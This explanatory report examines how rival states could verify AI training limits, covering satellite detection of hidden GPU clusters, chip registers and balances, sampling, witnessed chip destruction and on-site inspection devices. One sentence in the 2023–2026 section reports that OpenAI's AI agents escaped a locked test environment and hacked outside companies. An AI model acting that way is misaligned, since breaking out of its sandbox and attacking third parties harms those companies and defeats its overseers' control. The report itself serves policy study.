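Patton and Podvig say that a day is too little time to remove a missile after the draw. The state would repeat the demonstration every six months. To prove that the video shows the right silo, the crew could paint a pattern beside it for satellites to photograph later.

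They also suggest that a state could place barriers in front of its nuclear weapons bunkers during a crisis, so that radar satellites could confirm that nobody had moved the barriers. A state could also publish orbital data for its satellites that others could check. They outline field experiments for all three ideas but report no results.

### When the accuser says the state chose what to show

Patton and Podvig acknowledge that when a state controls what it reveals in a voluntary display, others can dispute the result. They cite the 9M729, a missile that the United States said broke a treaty. Russia showed it to foreign military attachés in January 2019, but the dispute continued.

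The random draw partly answers the objection, because the state does not choose which silo to open. Suppose it secretly keeps 150 missiles, 50 more than it promised, and lists the silos holding the extra 50 as empty. Each draw then has a 25% chance of picking one of those silos, and eight draws over four years have a 90% chance of picking at least one. The state would then have to open that silo or refuse in public.

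The state could still cheat by leaving the 50 extra silos off the secret list and entering 50 of the truly empty ones twice, with different random numbers so that the codes differ. Every silo it opened would then be empty. The draw picks two entries to guard against this, but the chance that both are for the same silo is only about 0.25%. If the state made a new list each time, 20 demonstrations over a decade would have only about a 5% chance of exposing it. Revealing 40 entries in a single draw would raise the chance of catching it above 80%, but would also show an enemy where many of the empty silos are.

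The worked example shortens each code to eight characters, which would let a state search by computer for a different silo and random number that produce the same code. A real protocol would have to publish the codes in full.

Checking silos drawn from the state's list of 300 cannot reassure an accuser who thinks the weapons are somewhere else. The state wrote the list, and it may also have missiles on trucks or submarines. Satellites can look for unlisted silos, which are large and take a long time to build, but they are much less likely to find a single bomb in a warehouse. If the accuser thinks a cheating state would keep its weapons off the list nine times in ten, even a perfect demonstration at the listed sites has a detection probability of only 0.1 and will barely change the accuser's mind.

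The state could let the accuser add sites to the list before each draw. That would answer the complaint more directly, but it would amount to accepting challenge inspections and their security risks.

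## 2023 to 2026: how small a hidden training cluster can be seen from outside

No international agreement limits AI training yet, so no state has had to prove that it has no hidden training cluster. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the means to set such limits. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026), including those of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

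The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow everyone down together (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

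Anthropic called for a globally coordinated slowdown or pause in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

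The companies' proposals depend on access from inside. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. None of this would reveal a cluster that a government had never mentioned. To find one without that government's help, a rival would need spies, informers and national technical means (its own satellites and other remote sensors).

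### Power and cooling at three sizes

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well such methods work as clusters get smaller. They compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and divided verification into three tasks: controlling what monitored chips do, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that a state has hidden. They concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail first, because the other two tasks deal with chips that inspectors already know about.

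A running chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a training cluster needs cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. The equipment becomes less distinctive as the cluster shrinks.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Similar equipment elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
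| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Comparable air conditioning on 43% of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these clusters fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, which is small for a building with cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3% of smaller ones. All the equipment for a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container.

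In the best direct test, Joshua Clymer built a program to classify satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, as the threshold above which satellites can reliably detect data centres.

The boundary is uncertain. The four missed sites drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start detecting sites anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to rule out chance, since a program that caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

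Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis. The analysis shows that a 10 MW site can be detected, but does not establish the smallest site that anyone could detect. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

### Electricity records and other clues

Electricity use is another clue, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But many other sites have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing hundreds of megawatts. Smelters and paper mills also run continuously. A 0.1 MW cluster uses about as much power as many ordinary businesses, of which the United States alone has millions.

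A rival would also have trouble getting the records, since they belong to utilities in the accused state. Most other methods have similar limits. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the country's airspace. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals must be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching a whole country. Intercepting communications reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster.

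Informers can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, but a small site has fewer employees who could inform and leaves fewer permits and sales records. Combining methods helps when they fail for different reasons. For example, a building with unremarkable cooling may still use a suspicious amount of power.

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten say outsiders cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They describe their evidence on concealment as very uncertain, so the range is an informed judgment. Chip production totals also set a rough upper limit on a hidden cluster's size, but that limit is far above 100,000.

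### Watching a known site and finding an unknown one

Satellites are good at checking claims about a site that analysts already know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers two very large data centres. The builder of one, at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August.

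The other site was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips that xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. Researchers who counted its cooling units estimated its power at 200 to 500 MW, a range that includes the published figure of 300 MW. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permits for 15, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints.

The same analyst thought satellite images were poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Even a site of 50 to 100 MW or more may look like a generic industrial building, and some designs show no clear sign of cooling. This view is more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion, partly because recognising a data centre in a chosen image is easier than searching a whole country. If software wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, searching a million of them would produce 10,000 false leads.

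Buying the images would be a smaller problem for a government than having analysts investigate the leads. Commercial prices start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering a country of a million square kilometres would cost at least $15 million.

Archived satellite images give an accuser several chances to notice a large new site. A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation, and satellites may capture the layout inside before the roof goes on. A small cluster in an existing building, however, may involve no visible construction.

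The research institute Epoch AI has made the broadest public survey of AI data centers. Its staff look for sites in news reports, permits and company documents, then use satellite images to count cooling units and estimate power. By November 2025 they had located about 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

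The 15% figure is not a detection probability, because Epoch AI was looking for the largest sites and was still expanding its search. A government with more staff and better satellites should find more. But Epoch AI also relied on public documents that a covert program would have no reason to publish. It warned that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Its estimate of a site's cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so it may be hard to tell whether even a visible site exceeds a compute cap.

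### What a small cluster could train

A small cluster can do the same computation as a large one if it runs for longer. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, N chips complete C operations in

T = C / (0.4 × 10^15 × N) seconds

The table applies this to three sizes of training run.

| H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
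|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

A cap of 10^25 operations would be fairly easy to check from outside if a cheating state had to finish a run that size within a month, because it would need about 10,000 chips. If it could take ten months, it would need only about 1,000 chips, and their cooling equipment would look like a hotel's.

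Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals to cap AI training. Two would ban training above 10^27 operations, one above 10^25 and one above 10^24. The first two would also limit a cluster's speed, one to the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s and the other to about 100,000, and satellites could help enforce those limits. The strictest proposal, which Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025, would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, which are far too small for satellites to distinguish.

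### Why the size that matters keeps falling

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set performance records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credited this to rapid algorithmic progress. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could train a model using 10^26 operations in about 290 days.

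*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Another user replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more computing power. A covert program would also need to know Anthropic's methods or discover equally good ones. The disclosure therefore shows what a skilled developer can do with 10^26 operations, but not that every state with 10,000 chips could do the same.

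Estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given AI capability is falling vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier finding that it fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. The paper's own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which includes the later stages of training, estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall each year.

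In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that the result depends on a few inefficient models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for weaker methods, so later models could easily match them with far less. The reader expected that excluding these models would give a result close to earlier estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many capability tests on one scale, found faster progress than earlier work did, but its results were broadly consistent with that work.

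Even the slow estimate of threefold a year matters for verification, because in about two years 1,000 chips would be able to do what takes 10,000 today. At 16-fold a year, reaching that point would take ten months, and at 60-fold about seven.

A state might also skip pretraining by starting from an existing model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining used 90 to 99% of training computation when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that developers now gain much of their models' ability from other methods. In Kaplan's data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations. A cluster of 100 H100s could perform that many operations in 29 days, so no satellite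 survey could enforce the limit.

More efficient chips also make the search harder. A 10 MW site holds 10,000 H100-equivalents only if its chips are about as efficient as the H100. If a newer chip does twice as much work for the same electricity, the same site holds 20,000, and a cluster can be twice as powerful as before and still escape detection by satellite.

### What a clean satellite survey is worth

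How much a survey that finds nothing should reassure an accuser depends on the size of the cluster the accuser fears. Nobody has published detection probabilities for each size, so the detection probabilities below (d) are assumptions that roughly follow Koopmanschap and Barten's judgments. The accuser starts out 50% confident that the state has a hidden cluster of the given size, then updates using Bayes' theorem when the survey finds nothing.

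| H100-equivalents | d, no concealment | Belief after a clean survey | d, active concealment | Belief after a clean survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.6 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 17% | 0.3 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 47% | 0.05 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 49.7% | 0 | 50% |

An accuser will usually focus on the last two columns, because a state that breaks an agreement has a strong reason to hide the cluster. On these assumptions, a survey that finds nothing is useful evidence against a cluster of 100,000, weak evidence against one of 10,000, and almost no evidence against smaller ones.

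In practice the accuser does not know what size to look for. Suppose it thinks a guilty state would conceal its cluster and is equally likely to have any of the four sizes. A clean survey then lowers its belief in a hidden cluster only from 50% to 43%. The share of suspected cases involving clusters of 1,000 or fewer rises from half to 64%, and more satellite images would do little to reveal them.

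Even an innocent state may have buildings that look suspicious in a survey, just as it may have ambiguous fermenters. A large country has many data centres, cryptocurrency mines and factories with heavy cooling, and the state can clear a suspicious building only by disclosing something about what it contains.

A survey also loses value over time. Suppose training a forbidden model within a month takes 100,000 H100s today. If the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, 10,000 will be enough in about two years. An equally thorough survey would then leave the accuser's belief at 41% instead of 29%, even if the state had done nothing in the meantime.

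## Declarations and chip records that would limit the size of a hidden cluster

Satellites cannot reliably detect clusters smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so most recent proposals start from the chips instead of the buildings. If the parties know how many chips exist and can account for most of them, a hidden cluster can be no larger than the remainder. A chip register would supply that account by recording the owner and location of every covered AI chip from manufacture to disposal. Koopmanschap and Barten found a register of chip locations in seven of the eight proposals they compared.

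### Why the proposals follow chips

Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that a state could split a large training run among sites too small to notice. A run that needs 100,000 chips might use 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if the split made the run 30% more expensive, a government could afford it.

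A rule covering every large data centre would mostly affect sites without AI chips, because AI accounted for less than 20% of the electricity that data centres used in 2024. Some of those sites run classified government networks. Inspectors allowed inside would still look for AI chips.

The supply of chips is much easier to watch. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 relevant factories. The manufacturers know how many chips they made, so an importing state cannot reduce that total, just as Iraq could not change its supplier's list of the 819 missiles it had received.

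### Three proposals for keeping track of chips

Scher and Thiergart would first have each country report the data centres that house its AI chips, count the chips, and keep a register of where they are and who owns them. Inspectors would visit and check that a random sample of the listed chips was there. Later, chips might report their own location by answering timed signals from servers around the world, since a quick answer cannot come from far away. Scher and Thiergart think this method would take two to four years to develop. A state that extracted a chip's secret key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

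*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. A state would declare which large clusters it owns and how it uses them. Inspectors would check that the declared uses are real and permitted, and that there are no undeclared uses on declared or hidden clusters.

A chip register helps only with finding hidden clusters, because it does not record what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues say inspectors need not check how owners use their computing power if an agreement limits only how much anyone may own. To look for hidden clusters, inspectors would pick chips at random and verify their owners and locations, from the factory until the chips are destroyed.

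*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty. Under the draft, any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger sites and use them remotely. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one would gather chips together, leaving inspectors fewer places to count and guard.

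Each state would submit its register within 120 days and update it every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and a central technical body would have to approve the move. This rule would also make sampling more reliable, because a state could otherwise move one set of chips between two sites and show it to inspectors twice.

The 120-day deadline for states to find and register every covered cluster may be too strict. Scher and colleagues expect, in their own planning table, that registering clusters of 16 H100s will take until the second year, so an honest government could miss the deadline and start out in breach.

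The size limit also leaves a gap, because a state could collect 10,000 H100s in 625 sets of 16 without having to register them, although the draft would forbid linking them for training. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tightened the definition to also cover any set of chips with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of training secretly on scattered chips and requires five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from smaller published experiments, so the real effect could differ.

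### What a declaration should contain

The MIRI draft would require a register to list each chip's location, type and serial number, and how the chips are connected. The list omits owners, which both other proposals include. To support a material balance, a declaration would also need a history of how chips arrived and left, with records that someone else can check.

| Entry | Supporting records | Could the state recreate it later? |
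|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Photographed serial numbers, suppliers' sales lists | No, because a later count cannot show what was there on the first day |
| Purchases | Invoices, customs papers | Usually, because the seller and the exporting country have copies |
| Domestic production | Factory output and test logs | Rarely |
| Transfers | Delivery papers signed by both sides | Only if one side kept its copy |
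| Failures | Maintenance logs, warranty claims | Rarely |
| Scrapping | Serial numbers, certificate signed by a witness | No |
| Location | Site plans, power bills | Yes for today, but not for past dates |
| Owner | Contracts, company accounts | Usually |

The state therefore needs to count its opening stock of chips and start logging failures, scrapping and domestic production on the first day. It should also save hourly electricity readings, which a utility may discard even if it keeps monthly bills for years. A lost invoice is less serious if the seller has a copy. South Africa's uranium account survived partly because its plants had kept operating records for much longer than the rules required.

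Inspectors can also check records from different sources against each other. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW. If its operator reports that 1,000 chips have failed and gone into storage, and the others are as busy as before, the site should use about 1 MW less. If its power use does not fall, the 1,000 chips may still be running, or unregistered chips may have replaced them. To hide this, the state would have to alter the utility's records as well as the maintenance log. Baker and colleagues also propose financial audits. A state could forge the accounts, but this would be riskier if employees could safely report it.

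### Working the balance

A state's chip balance works like the one for nuclear material:

expected stock = opening stock + purchases + domestic production − exports − scrapped chips

Suppose a state starts with 900,000 chips, imports 150,000, makes 60,000, exports 10,000 and scraps 40,000. It should have 1,060,000 left. If a full count finds 1,056,000, 4,000 are unaccounted for. If the missing chips are H100s and someone has linked them in a hidden cluster, they could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 72 days.

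Chips are easier to account for than plutonium solution or anthrax because inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers. A well-kept register might therefore account for almost every chip, but today's figures are much rougher.

| World stock | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made | 20.2 |
| Traced to large US companies | 15.7 |
| Attributed to owners in China | 1.12 |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 |

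About 4.5 million H100-equivalents therefore have no named corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but a million chips would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000.

Even the 15.7 million is less certain than the word "traced" suggests, because nobody followed individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that its production figures come from company reports, analysts and news coverage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* divides those totals among the main owners, but knowing which company owns a chip does not show which country the chip is in. A 1% error in the world total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000.

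Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents can add to the error. Epoch AI counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a mistake about which models a company owns changes the total even if the number of chips is right. A register should count physical chips by model and convert them afterwards.

### Sampling the register

Inspectors do not need to examine a million chips to test whether a register is correct. If 1% of the entries are false and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one false entry is

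1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

For a given share of false entries, the size of the register hardly affects how many checks inspectors need. In the example above, 1% would be about 10,000 chips, so 300 checks are a good test for false entries covering a cluster of that size. If only 1,000 entries were false, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of finding one.

These checks test only the chips that the state declared. To find undeclared chips, inspectors need a list from another source, such as the manufacturers' records of sales to that state. They could draw 300 serial numbers from those records and ask to see each chip, or proof that it has left the country or been destroyed. If the state had left 1% of the chips in those records out of its declaration, inspectors would again have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This method covers only chips that the manufacturers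 know they sold to the state.

### Chips sold before the register began

Millions of AI chips were in use before anyone proposed a register, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Manufacturers' records would give the wrong location for some of these chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

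Diverted chips can show up as a gap in another country's records. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, a shortfall of about 50,000. These figures don't show where the missing chips went, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China.

Even the Chinese government may not know how many chips were smuggled in, because they passed through brokers and shell companies. If it searched honestly and declared 400,000, an accuser who believed the top of Epoch AI's range would conclude that China was hiding another 1.2 million, while one who believed the bottom would see that the declaration exceeded their estimate. An agreement could narrow this gap by promising not to punish owners who come forward. Scher and colleagues also suggest buying chips from their owners, or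 offering cheap electricity to those who move them into monitored sites.

A hidden cluster could become more capable even as its chips wear out, because training methods can improve. Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips and a quarter of the remaining ones fail each year. After four years, about 32,000 still work. But if the computation needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, those 32,000 chips can do what 2.6 million could have done at the start. This is one reason the MIRI draft would also restrict research into more efficient training.

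### Chips made at home

Manufacturers' records are good evidence against an importing state because the manufacturer is usually in another country. But China already makes some of its own AI chips, including Huawei's, and an accuser may not trust a Chinese factory's output figures any more than a government declaration. UNSCOM had the same difficulty in Iraq, where it accounted for nearly all the imported missiles but not for those Iraq made itself.

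Under the MIRI draft, monitoring would begin when a factory makes the processor and its memory, and continue through packaging, testing and assembly. Any factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The parties could also limit total production, so that no state builds up a large stock and then leaves the agreement.

Inspectors could check a factory's output against its inputs. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 silicon wafers, each with room for 60 chips, and reports that 55% of the chips worked. It should have made 330,000 working chips. If the true share was 60%, it made 360,000, and the extra 30,000 would fill three clusters of 10,000. An outsider would struggle to tell 55% from 60% from the wafers alone. But if each finished chip needs six stacks of memory, those extra chips would require 180,000 more stacks. Inspectors could find those purchases in a foreign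 memory supplier's sales records, though the check would fail if the state also made its own memory.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can build a covert factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. That would change if much simpler chips became good enough for dangerous training, but they expect a factory for those chips would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

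### Scrapped chips need witnesses

The state in the example scrapped 40,000 chips. If nobody saw this happen, an accuser could suppose that all 40,000 still work, enough for four clusters of 10,000. An honest state could not disprove this by showing shredded circuit boards, just as Iraq could not show which missile parts had gone into its metal ingots.

Iraq's experience leads directly to the MIRI draft's rule that a broken chip counts as working until the central body has certified its destruction. States could not destroy chips without oversight or resell salvaged parts without permission. Certification protects an honest state as well as its accusers, because it gives the state a certificate it can produce years later.

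The draft leaves the method to an annex. In a sound procedure, the operator would store failed chips under seal until a witness arrives. The witness would match each serial number with the register and test a sample to rule out dummies, since Iraq once planted false missile remains for inspectors to find. The witness would then watch the destruction and sign the certificate with the operator. The count has to come first because nobody can count shredded chips. The operator could save failed chips for one visit every few months, so the work need not interrupt normal business.

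Chips that owners threw away before the agreement have no such certificates. Warranty claims might account for some of them, and the rest would add to the uncertainty about the opening stock. Governments could reduce that uncertainty by asking owners now to keep their dead chips.

### Agreeing on a margin of error

Any register of a million chips will contain mistakes, such as a mistyped serial number or a chip listed in the wrong building. If 0.5% of an honest state's entries are wrong, inspectors who check 300 entries will find at least one mistake 78% of the time, so a rule that allowed no mistakes would usually fail an honest state.

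If the parties instead agreed to accept up to four wrong entries in 300, the honest state would pass about 98% of the time, and a state with 3% false entries would still fail about 95% of the time. The parties should choose these numbers before the count, because afterwards the accused state would want whatever margin covered its result and its accuser would want a narrower one.

The balance also needs a margin wide enough to cover genuine losses but narrower than the cluster the parties fear. With a cap of 10,000 linked chips, they might allow 5,000 to be unaccounted for, so the 4,000 missing chips in the example would not count as a violation. Baker and colleagues support leaving such a buffer because a state could combine a small hidden cluster with undeclared use of its declared chips. They suggest setting the limit for each at half the overall threshold.

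The margin should apply to the running total. If it reset each year, a state could remove 4,000 chips annually and have 12,000 after three years without exceeding the margin.

A larger gap should lead first to questions and a recount. Baker and colleagues describe responding to unclear evidence by first requesting clarification and investigating the site or company more closely. More intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of some clusters and partial penalties could follow. They do not propose a numerical margin. The parties would also need to specify what evidence would close a gap, which UNMOVIC did for Iraq only days before the war.

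States also need a safe way to correct mistakes in their declarations, since even Iraq's truthful corrections damaged its credibility. An agreement could treat errors as routine when a state reports them in its regular 90-day update, and reserve suspicion for errors that inspectors find first or that repeatedly hide the same kind of chip.

There may be no workable margin of error for the largest chip owners. US companies own about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, so a 0.1% error in their records would be 15,700, enough for a cluster that exceeds a 10,000-chip cap. A margin that allowed for honest mistakes would therefore also allow for a forbidden cluster. The United States could then have a register that is accurate by ordinary business standards and still be unable to satisfy China with records alone.

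## Standing access for inspectors and its cost to the inspected state

Because records alone may not satisfy an accuser, most proposals would also let inspectors into data centres. Standing access is a continuing right to enter sites, see records and interview staff, which the parties agree on before anyone makes an accusation. Iraq, by contrast, opened up to inspectors in early 2003 under threat of invasion, so its accusers could attribute the cooperation to the threat and expect it to end when the troops left.

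### Why it helps to agree on access early

Regular visits give inspectors a baseline. After a year of monthly visits to a data centre, they know how much power it normally uses, how many servers it holds and how often a label is wrong. If they later visit because of an accusation, they can tell an ordinary error from a real change.

A state can also prepare for visits it expects. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, advised governments not to put AI data centres beside sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that later inspections would reveal less. A government facing a sudden demand has no time to separate the two, and if it tries, it appears to be hiding something.

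Early agreement also makes a later refusal stronger evidence of guilt. An innocent state may refuse a sudden demand because inspectors could learn things that would help an attacker, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. If 90% of guilty states and 40% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal would raise an accuser's belief in guilt from 50% to 69%. After years of routine visits, innocent states have already accepted this risk, and perhaps only 2% would turn inspectors away on a given day. If 40% of guilty states did so, a refusal would raise the belief from 50% to 95%.

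Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could define refusing access as a violation in itself. Such a rule would need an exception for a state under attack, since Iran's refusals after it was bombed in June 2025 are hard to interpret.

Inspection agreements can take a long time to reach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's model agreement for inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded. It suggests starting with trial inspections of only the largest AI clusters.

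### What past treaties allowed

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 review by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from Uppsala University, counted 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Under treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Under treaties with more members, an international body supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. These bodies used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

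Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and send people when something looked wrong. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. But the counts cover only what negotiators wrote into treaties and don't measure how well those provisions worked. An agreement between only the United States and China would also belong to the group of treaties in which states nearly always inspected each other.

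The review also found ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that forbid concealment, all in treaties between two states. The count may be incomplete, because Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which has many members. Their draft treaty on AI contains both prohibitions. A ban on concealment would help an accuser, because hiding a data centre's cooling units under a false roof would break the treaty whatever the building contained.

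### Inspectors and cameras at declared data centres

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let thirty American inspectors live beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. For thirteen years, inspectors there watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar arrangement for data centres. Both sides would monitor the fence and gates, and inspectors would probably install their own cameras pointed at the chips. Scher and Thiergart think joint monitoring of the gates could be ready in under two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras.

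This would reduce doubt about whether the registered chips are still there and whether anyone has added or altered any, but not about what the chips are computing, which a camera cannot see, or about any other building in the country. Baker and colleagues therefore treat cameras and inspections as supplements to stronger checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

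Staffing could be difficult. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors need an engineer's skills to judge whether a training program is what its owner says it is, though not to count chips. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written approval for every training run above 10^22 operations.

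### Devices that record what a cluster does

Power meters are the simplest such device. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that tamper-detecting meters could report a chip's energy use, but not what the chip was computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that if inspectors rely on power readings alone, an owner could run some undeclared work on a declared cluster undetected. Inspectors can reduce the amount by re-running the declared work on their own hardware and measuring the power it needs.

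Harack and colleagues judged which kinds of agreement governments could verify in 2025, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips with another state | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
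| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

For data centres, they describe two methods. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that lets two parties run an agreed test on private data and see only the result. The other needs new equipment on the network cables. Both also need a new, neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together.

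*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for equipment of this second kind. The device would sit on every cable between a cluster and the outside world and compute hashes of the traffic, the same kind of code that Patton and Podvig would publish for missile silos. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the owner would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick a hash and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would check the data against the declared work without showing it to the inspectors.

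The device would make it hard to send a forbidden model out of the cluster by cable unnoticed, but it would not stop anyone from training one inside. Someone could also carry the model out on a disk, so the device works only if inspectors monitor the building too. Nobody has built one yet, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Experts disagree about whether hardware checks could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board heard estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even the optimistic estimates apply only to clusters whose location inspectors already know.

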